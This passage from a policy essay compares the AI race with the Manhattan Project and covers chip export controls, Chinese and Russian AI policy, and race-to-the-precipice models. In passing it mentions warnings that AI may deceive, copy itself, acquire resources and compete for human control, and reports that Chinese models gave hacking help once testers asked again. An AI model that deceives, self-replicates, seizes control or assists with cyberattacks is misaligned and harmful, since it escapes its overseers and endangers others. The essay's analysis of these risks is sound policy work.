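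Historians disagree about how serious the German effort was. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that it was a weapons program and that the scientists knew what they were doing. Others think the Germans never understood how a bomb would work and never properly started on one. Either way, Germany didn't build the enormous factories that a bomb required.

The United States began its full-scale effort to build the bomb just after Germany had given up on its own. General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942. By Ord's figures, more than 99 percent of American wartime spending on the bomb came after the German decision.

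It isn't entirely clear when the Allies learned that they were racing alone. According to the abstract of a conference talk, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects for an Atomic Bomb?*, official accounts hold that the United States knew nothing about the German effort until the war ended. It also discusses a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence, reported the German decision in 1942, but there is little evidence for this. Preston (2017) thinks the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered. But Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had heard enough about the German effort by late 1944 to resign.

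Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on the German project, since fear of it was a main reason for their own. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water for Germany's reactor research. But Groves's intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, did most of its work after the Normandy landings. The Allies were evidently more willing to attack the German project than to find out whether it was still trying to make a bomb. This is a bad precedent for MAIM, which requires governments to know what they are sabotaging.

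After the war, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientist who led the intelligence mission, told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away," Time reported.

### Why the work went on

In *Rotblat Account*, written four decades after the events, Rotblat recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Hitler. Late that year it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, so he asked to leave. Intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing him of being a spy. He showed that the accusations were false, but the officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

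Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist to resign for this reason, although many others had joined because of Germany. Those who stayed most often told him they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

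Other scientists stayed on the project and objected from inside. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck warned in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan could start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A scientific panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, looked for a demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender and reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one.

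In July, Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full surrender terms and had refused them. The petition never reached Truman, because it went through James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, who opposed it. Groves then fired many of the signers. According to Szilárd, Byrnes had earlier said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. After the bombings, many scientists formed groups to prevent further such attacks and campaign for international control of nuclear energy (Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*).

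The government had serious reasons to continue. It was still fighting Japan, and many estimates of the deaths from an invasion were far higher than the number the bombs would kill. But those weren't the reasons people like Rotblat had joined. American researchers who join a crash program because they fear a Chinese superintelligence can't assume that the program will end if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

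### What the race cost and what it won

The American program cost $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, about $30 billion in 2016 money. Stine gives $2.2 billion because she counts spending through 1946. An early estimate had been $148 million. The total cost was still only as much as nine days of American war spending. At its peak in 1944, the program took 0.4 percent of American GDP, a share that today would be more than $100 billion a year. It employed about 125,000 people at its height, and around 500,000 worked on it at some point, because conditions were bad and many workers left.

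The Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on the bomb for four years. The United States couldn't use this monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union, so a long lead in a revolutionary weapon didn't amount to a decisive advantage. Those who expect superintelligence to provide such an advantage can fairly reply that the first atomic bombs were few and that superintelligence would be far more powerful. But their argument then has to rest on what AI could do, with little support from the history of the bomb.

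Spying shortened the American monopoly on the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets detailed documents on the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, atomic spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium suitable for a bomb, which Soviet scientists hadn't realized. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, so without it their first test might have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949.

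The Soviets also learned a lot from information that wasn't secret. They noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and guessed that their work had become secret. In August 1945 the US government published a report on the project so that everyone would know which facts remained secret. It then removed a sentence about a technical problem in reactors from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion. But the most valuable secret was that a bomb could work at all, and the United States revealed that by bombing Hiroshima.

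Ord thinks an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. If he is right, a country that builds powerful AI first and plans to make it safe later may lose its lead before it does. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the rest of the work. Aschenbrenner proposes much tighter security, which might help, but the Soviets got the bomb design even though Groves had a laboratory in the desert, wartime powers and a willingness to investigate people as harmless as Rotblat.

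### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead. A month later the Gaither Report, prepared for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap." American officials feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

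Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later recalled seeing Air Force and CIA estimates there that the Soviets could have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, would almost certainly have them by 1961, and would have thousands later in the decade. By his account, new intelligence in 1961 put the actual number at four, all at a single site. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages."

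Ellsberg concluded from this that if the Soviets could have built hundreds of missiles and chose not to, they probably weren't planning a surprise attack, and much of his work had responded to a threat that didn't exist. As in 1944, the discovery didn't stop the American buildup.

The missile gap resembles today's rivalry more than the race with Germany does in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union weren't at war. It also shows how a government can encourage a race by exaggerating its own progress. Officials in Beijing or Washington who boast about AI to impress voters or investors may frighten the other side into spending more.

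But these two cases can't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals, because people who warn against racing chose them for being mistakes. American officials also made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb. In the 1970s, Soviet leaders assumed the United States was secretly cheating on the treaty banning biological weapons. President Nixon had shut down the American program, but the Soviets built the largest biological weapons program in history.

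### A bomb and a general technology

Stine compares the Manhattan Project with the Apollo program and federal energy research, and thinks it mattered that the first two turned a threat into one concrete goal. Energy research had several goals, some of which conflicted, and AI resembles it in this respect. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate AI races with China, including races to invent, to use AI in the economy and to shape the technology that other countries adopt. A country could reach AGI first and still do badly in the other races. Someone who expects AGI to be decisive will think winning that race settles the others, so this objection works mainly against people who want general technological leadership and invoke the bomb to argue for it.

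The government also owned the Manhattan Project and was its only customer. Roosevelt could have slowed it down or canceled it with an order. AI companies have their own money and customers, so a president would need legal authority to do the same to them. The project needed less regulation only because the state already controlled it, which weakens the argument, sometimes made, that the project is a reason to put off regulating AI.

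Secrecy made more sense in 1942 than it would for most AI work. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of it was meant to keep the Germans from learning about the bomb, and Ord thinks signs of the American effort did speed up the German one slightly. But secrecy also kept Americans from asking whether the project still had a purpose. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what Stine calls "essentially a 'blank check'" without knowing what it was. Roosevelt sent word to his scientists to stay out of policy. An AI project of this size would be hard to hide, but officials could still hide their evidence about China.

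The physicists knew they had succeeded when the test bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. AGI has no such test, because a model can be better than people at some tasks and worse at others for years. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China a deal once American victory is clear. Without such a test, someone in Washington would have to decide when the United States had won, and officials in Beijing would have to agree. Even the bomb didn't end the nuclear race. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the next year the Soviets tested a weapon that partly used fusion.

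The bomb mostly endangered the people it was used against, and about 140,000 people had died from the attack on Hiroshima by the end of 1945. But in 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, later recalled that he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk that. So at least one of the people in charge thought some risks would justify losing the race, even to Hitler.

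Teller's colleagues calculated that a bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but because of wartime secrecy nobody outside the project could check their work. Experts can also get such predictions wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with three times the force they had predicted. AI developers face a harder version of Teller's problem, because no known calculation can settle whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. A rule requiring outsiders to review the evidence before a dangerous training run would provide the outside check that secrecy prevented in 1942.

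### Whether China has drawn the better lesson

Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, believe American officials have misunderstood why the Manhattan Project succeeded. In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), they argue that the bomb came more from decades of government support for basic science, openness among allies and an ability to attract talent than from a three-year dash. They say China is now applying these lessons by investing in talent and funding research steadily.

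The history supports the argument about talent. Fourteen past or future Nobel laureates left Germany soon after Hitler came to power. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 also emigrated. Many of those who fled were Jewish, and some later helped the British and American programs.

All the scientific work on the bomb made up only about 8 percent of the cost, but spending more could not have added many more first-rate physicists in the time available.

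The claim about China is weaker. Steady funding is easy to copy, but openness among allies isn't an obvious strength of the Chinese system, and the article's title is an overstatement if the United States is still ahead, as Finke estimates. Openness also exposed the Manhattan Project to spying, since Fuchs reached Los Alamos through the alliance with Britain. Still, if Burnham and Fixler are right about what wins a long technological competition, American politicians should worry more about universities and visas than about whether AI companies have to report accidents.

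### What the history supports

Supporters of racing are right that the danger in 1939 was credible. German scientists had discovered fission, and their government had started work on it early. Germany later spent more on its V-2 rockets than America did on the bomb, so it could probably have afforded one. A Nazi monopoly would have been catastrophic. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew, even though it made a German bomb slightly more likely. Rotblat himself admitted that he might do the same again. A government can reasonably start to prepare before it has proof that a rival is building something so dangerous.

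Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Some critics go further and argue that without the Manhattan Project the bomb might have arrived a decade later, after Stalin's death, when the superpowers might have found it easier to control. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an online essay, guesses instead that the delay would have been several years and that several countries would then have built bombs at about the same time. Nobody can test either scenario, so neither should count for much in an argument about AI.

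The project's success is also weaker evidence for an AGI program than it looks. Ord distinguishes work that needs insight from work that needs "grind," meaning large amounts of money and ordinary labor. Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on grind, such as the huge uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A crash AI program could likewise build data centers and power stations very quickly. But alignment seems to depend much more on insight, so the program might speed up AI's abilities more than the research needed to control them. The Commission's recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" has this problem, since both of its specific actions concern contracts and supplies. The Genesis Mission, which borrows the comparison for scientific research, has the same problem to a much smaller degree.

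The strongest remaining argument from the Manhattan Project is for finding out what a rival is doing, and continuing to check. In 1939 it made sense to fund research in case Germany built a bomb. By 1944 the United States was spending 0.4 percent of its GDP on the project, and better intelligence about Germany would have been cheap by comparison. It might not have changed Roosevelt's decision, because he was also at war with Japan, but he would have known whether Germany was still a reason to build the bomb.

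A government that starts a crash program for AI could decide in advance what evidence about China would make it slow down or stop, and have people whose careers don't depend on the program judge that evidence. Congress could write both requirements into the law that funds the program. The Congress that funded the bomb in 1944 couldn't have done this, because hardly any of its members knew the project existed.

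## Whether China and Russia are racing

In 1944 American officials knew very little about what German physicists were doing. Their successors know far more about Chinese AI, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and anyone can test them. A high score shows that a Chinese company is close to the frontier. People often also use it to draw conclusions about what the Chinese government wants from AI or which rules the company had to follow, but the tests don't measure either.

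### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, by finding the older American model that performs as well as a new Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

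These numbers are less precise than they look. In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 144.6 on the index. Google had released one with nearly the same score in March, which puts DeepSeek about eight months behind. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score ranges from the score of an OpenAI model from January to slightly above that of one from April, so the true gap could be from seven to ten months.

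The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by four months on average. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though this isn't quite a comparison of countries.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that covers only hacking, puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The open-weight models AISI tested through most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI doesn't claim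 that Chinese developers will keep up this pace. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and neither Chinese model had matched them.

The American government's testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broader set of tests. Both institutes could be right, since a model can be closer to it in one field than in another.

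Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how wide that variation can be. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the parts of websites that users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites an overall ranking in which only two newly released American models did better. It also cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI."

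Then the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together on 41 security flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models. So a headline that was roughly true of building web pages was false of breaking into browsers. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models, because it comes from this one benchmark.

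The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the difference. Distillation can raise a model's scores without giving it all of the stronger model's abilities. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, they can follow American companies closely but would find it much harder to overtake them.

Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese AI look smaller than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index for a 2.7 percent difference between the two countries' best models. But a few points on a test can represent a lot of work. On the index that Epoch AI uses, only about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months later.

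In mid-2026, China was probably four to eight months behind, and closer in some kinds of work. Researchers at the country's top labs still said in September that they trailed by months or more, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. All of these estimates compare released models, so they would miss a stronger model that a company in either country had not released.

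### Access to chips

Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, while Moonshot used about 4 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, less than a hundredth as much. The Chinese model came out four months later and scored 145 on the index to Grok's 147. The figure for Grok is speculative, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that Moonshot used much less compute. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would not have covered Kimi K2 Thinking.

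Chinese companies use less compute partly because the United States has restricted their supply since October 2022, when the Biden administration limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Xi Jinping has responded by pushing for a self-sufficient Chinese AI industry, and the Party's proposals for the 2026–30 Five-Year Plan call for self-reliance in chips, algorithms and data, according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026).

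In December 2025 President Trump loosened the restrictions by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best, but it is far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been designing to comply with the export rules. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. Officials who favor such sales would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. That is a coherent trade policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that whichever country wins in AI will win the wider rivalry.

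Eleven months later the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Under a rule of November 16, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data center starts using them this way. Exporters must also get licenses for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because someone there might send them on illegally.

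The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By rough arithmetic, 750 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in four or five months. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for serious research without triggering the rule, but not enough to keep up with the largest American labs.

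The rule came out as Trump was leaving for China to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) expects the rule to hurt Chinese companies that train models abroad, but also says the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)). If smuggling is common, Chinese developers have more compute than official sales suggest, and the new rule will do less than intended.

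The same rule loosened one restriction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule removes the Biden administration's planned export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Nobody had ever enforced those controls.

### What China is trying to do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, denies that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world, though he doesn't dispute that it competes in AI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

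Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and Chinese leaders hadn't made it a national target. The leaders wanted to use AI throughout the economy so that China would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI was real but was among American companies.

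Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* develops the argument with Chinese documents from 2025 and 2026. AI+, the government's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The new Five-Year Plan mentions only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Officials also haven't gathered the country's scarce chips in one place, which a serious state project would require.

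The article also describes how useful the race has been to American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Later warnings are not necessarily sales pitches too. Transformer is not neutral either, because its author worked on the underlying research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

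A good deal of evidence suggests that China is racing. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), according to a debate in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. This may be partly a matter of translation, because the Chinese term also means "general-purpose AI," which could describe an ordinary chatbot. An American who reads "AGI" in a Chinese plan may therefore imagine something more dramatic than its drafters did. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns against concluding from China's success with practical applications that the country has lost interest in AGI.

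Evidence that Chinese companies are racing is harder to dismiss. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in AGI and plans for every department to grow to twice its present size or more. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a founder of Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), told employees that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself, the same process that people in the United States fear could lead to an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea." The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet think the same way about superintelligence.

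The Chinese state spends heavily on AI, but that spending can be interpreted in several ways. Funds guided by the state put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. Private investors in the United States put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025 alone. Much of the Chinese money also goes to robots, factories and hospitals, which a country with a shrinking workforce would want regardless of AGI. China is competing hard in those areas, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress."

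China appears to be racing the United States, at least over AI that can hack. The most convincing sign is how Chinese officials reacted when Anthropic, an American company, released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically. They responded with alarm and pressed domestic companies to match it, and in August Z.AI claimed to have done so. A month later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, Mint reports.

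The evidence for a state-led race to superintelligence is much weaker. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to win the rivalry probably wouldn't let its best companies give their models away, as China does. These releases don't prove peaceful intentions, because China could stop them at any time and companies that are behind have less to lose from openness. But if Beijing did begin a crash program, outsiders would probably see fewer open models, less published research, and chips moving from many companies to one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters story that China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, which is already a small sign of secrecy.

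Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim was therefore stronger in 2025 than it is now, and he warned that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, one Chinese participant complained that Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance," made it very hard to argue for safety in China.

### What Chinese developers may not do

China has quite a lot of restrictions on AI, though American opponents of regulation often claim it has none comparable. Most of China's restrictions have little to do with catastrophes.

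| Chinese measure | In effect | Main requirements | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies register algorithms that could shape public opinion, and let users switch off personal recommendations | No |
| Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Providers of services that could shape public opinion undergo a security assessment and register; content must reflect "core socialist values" | Only indirectly |
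| Labeling rules | September 2025 | Companies put visible labels and hidden data on content made by AI | No |
| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Providers of AI companions protect users, especially children, from emotional dependence and other harm | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Updated in 2025 and 2026 | Voluntary guidance on a wide range of risks | Yes, including loss of control |

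Chinese companies face tighter control than American ones when they release a chatbot. They have to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, whereas a San Francisco startup doesn't need anyone's permission. Chinese officials care a great deal about what the chatbot will say about the Communist Party. But the 2023 measures don't cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would do little to stop a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

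The rules on human-like services are meant to protect users. Regulators' December 2025 draft would have required companies to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when a user talked about suicide. These are sensible protections against a real harm, but they don't address the harm that people who fear superintelligence worry about.

Only the framework deals with that fear directly. The 2025 version warned that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself and end up "competing with humanity for control." According to Mint, the 2026 update added that AI is increasingly capable of deception. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on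 the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, jacquesthibs reports. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses only the journal's view.

Chinese officials have been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, and could one day make some of this guidance binding. Meanwhile, tests of Chinese models show that the present rules leave a gap in protection against cyberattacks. A model well trained to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square may still help someone hack into a hospital. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but usually agreed when the testers asked again.

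So the claim is false about AI rules in general but close to true about binding rules on catastrophic risk. Congress hasn't passed such rules either. California's law requires more of frontier developers on catastrophic risk than any of the Chinese measures in the table, and American companies still lead.

### Russia

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world." American speakers have quoted the line ever since as evidence of a race. They less often mention that he went on to say it would be undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead.

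Nine years later Russia is nowhere near leading. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex have built capable Russian-language models, but no Russian model has come close to the top of Epoch's index. Chips are a large part of the problem. Russia's most powerful publicly ranked supercomputer, which Yandex built in 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Nvidia left Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the American rule of November 2026 covers Russian companies as well as Chinese ones. Putin's remark did not predict what Russia would be able to do, which is a reason to be careful with dramatic quotations from Beijing too.

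However, Russia can use a frontier model without building one. The Russian company T-Bank based its T-Pro model on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Russian intelligence services and hackers can download any model that Chinese companies publish, including Kimi K3, as easily as anyone else.

On the battlefield, Russia needs much less computing power. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so both use AI that lets a drone continue toward its target after it loses contact. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and choose targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer that Russia had obtained despite sanctions. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such discoveries, but the report is plausible, because simple software can easily recognize a truck from the air. An American law on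 frontier AI wouldn't affect this kind of weapon, which uses a tiny fraction of the compute such laws cover.

The most alarming Russian system hardly depends on AI at all. The Soviet Union put Perimeter, or the "dead hand," into service in 1985 to make sure it could retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. People often describe it as a doomsday machine that fires by itself, but it is only semi-automatic:

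1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military high command.
4. If there have been explosions and the high command is silent, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decide to act, they fire special rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

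The full automation that Rendall and colleagues fear would mean removing the officers from Perimeter, Russia's system for nuclear retaliation. Soviet designers considered doing this, but their leaders refused. A Russian general confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. The system may have made war by mistake less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch at the first ambiguous warning.

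### What each rivalry justifies

China is four to eight months behind, so an American regulator has to consider how long a rule would delay American labs. Stopping every American lab for a year could lose the lead, though requiring two weeks of paperwork from a company could not. Anyone proposing such a halt needs either China's agreement or a good argument that the lead isn't worth keeping.

The short gap strengthens the case for rules on lab security, since the United States gains little by denying China chips if finished American models are poorly guarded. The gap also means that if an American company trains a model that is dangerously good at hacking, officials should expect someone to publish a similar one, with weak safeguards, within about half a year. Early government access to American models is valuable mainly because banks, hospitals and power companies could use those months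 to repair their systems.

The rivalry with China doesn't justify acting as though Beijing were already building superintelligence in secret. A regulator could reasonably hold emergency measures in reserve and watch for signs of a crash program, instead of now exempting American companies from duties that barely slow them down. China's own rules are also a weak excuse for such exemptions, since Chinese companies have narrowed the gap while getting official approval for their chatbots.

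Competition with Russia is no reason to delay rules on frontier AI, because Russia has no frontier developer that could benefit. Washington does have reasons to track the small chips that end up in drones, and to avoid boasts about AI that would give Russian commanders an argument for removing the human operators from Perimeter.

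## Whether rules cost the lead, and whether a lead buys safety

If China is only four to eight months behind, a rule that delays American developers by a month uses up an eighth to a quarter of their lead. Aschenbrenner would mind this more than most, because he wants to use the lead for safety work later. But some rules cause much shorter delays, and a country with a lead may not use it for safety at all. A few simple models help show which facts matter.

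### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its carefulness, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

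A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how able the others are, the ablest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Armstrong and colleagues call this lead Δ and find that

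safety of the winner = Δ / *e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*).

The risk of disaster is 1 minus that number. The formula comes from the runner-up's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. Suppose the leader's safety is *s*. The runner-up could win by being less careful than the leader by slightly more than Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful than that, the runner-up would gain by reducing its own safety enough to overtake it.

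A lead of 1 is the ground a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose, purely for illustration, that doing so would save a year:

| Lead | Δ | Risk of disaster at *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| Four months | 0.33 | 67% | 33% |
| Nearly ten months | 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

In this model, a lead increases safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that lengthens the lead by frightening the rival could easily reduce safety overall.

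More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If ability and precautions count about equally and the teams are fully hostile, the risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the risk falls to 50 and 80 percent. A team that sees a rival just behind it drops nearly all its precautions, while a team that doesn't know where it stands keeps some. This is a problem for people like Kreps who want the race to be more open, although a team that learns its rival is far behind can take more precautions.

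Armstrong and colleagues leave governments out of their model, but one can be added. Suppose two American labs are 0.05 apart, the best Chinese lab is 0.3 behind the leader, and all three are fully hostile. Without a law, the leading lab can keep a safety level of only 0.05, because the other American lab would overtake it at any higher level. A law requiring both American labs to reach 0.3 would cut the risk of disaster from 95 to 70 percent, and the Chinese lab could at best draw level by dropping every precaution.

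Under a stricter law, America would lose the race. If the law demanded complete safety, the Chinese lab could win with a safety level of just under 0.7. The risk of disaster would fall to about 30 percent, but the Chinese lab would have the AI. Whether that is better depends on how much worse one thinks a Chinese victory would be than an American one.

The model leaves out precautions that barely slow a team down and those that protect its lead, such as better security. In the model, the first team to finish gets everything, so someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has less reason to accept its numbers.

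### When safety research backfires

Making the technology safer does not always free a government from this trade-off. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that must decide whether to deploy a new technology before they have learned to control its dangers. If the states are holding back from the riskiest versions, research that makes those versions safer can tempt the states to deploy them. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver who gets better brakes drives faster.

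Suppose an army chooses a cautious AI system with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster over a more powerful one with a 30 percent chance. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 15 percent, and the army switches to it, tripling the overall risk. If they had reduced the risk to 2 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer. A partial solution to alignment might therefore do harm that a full solution wouldn't. A legal limit on acceptable risk can help by stopping the army from switching to a more powerful system that is still too dangerous.

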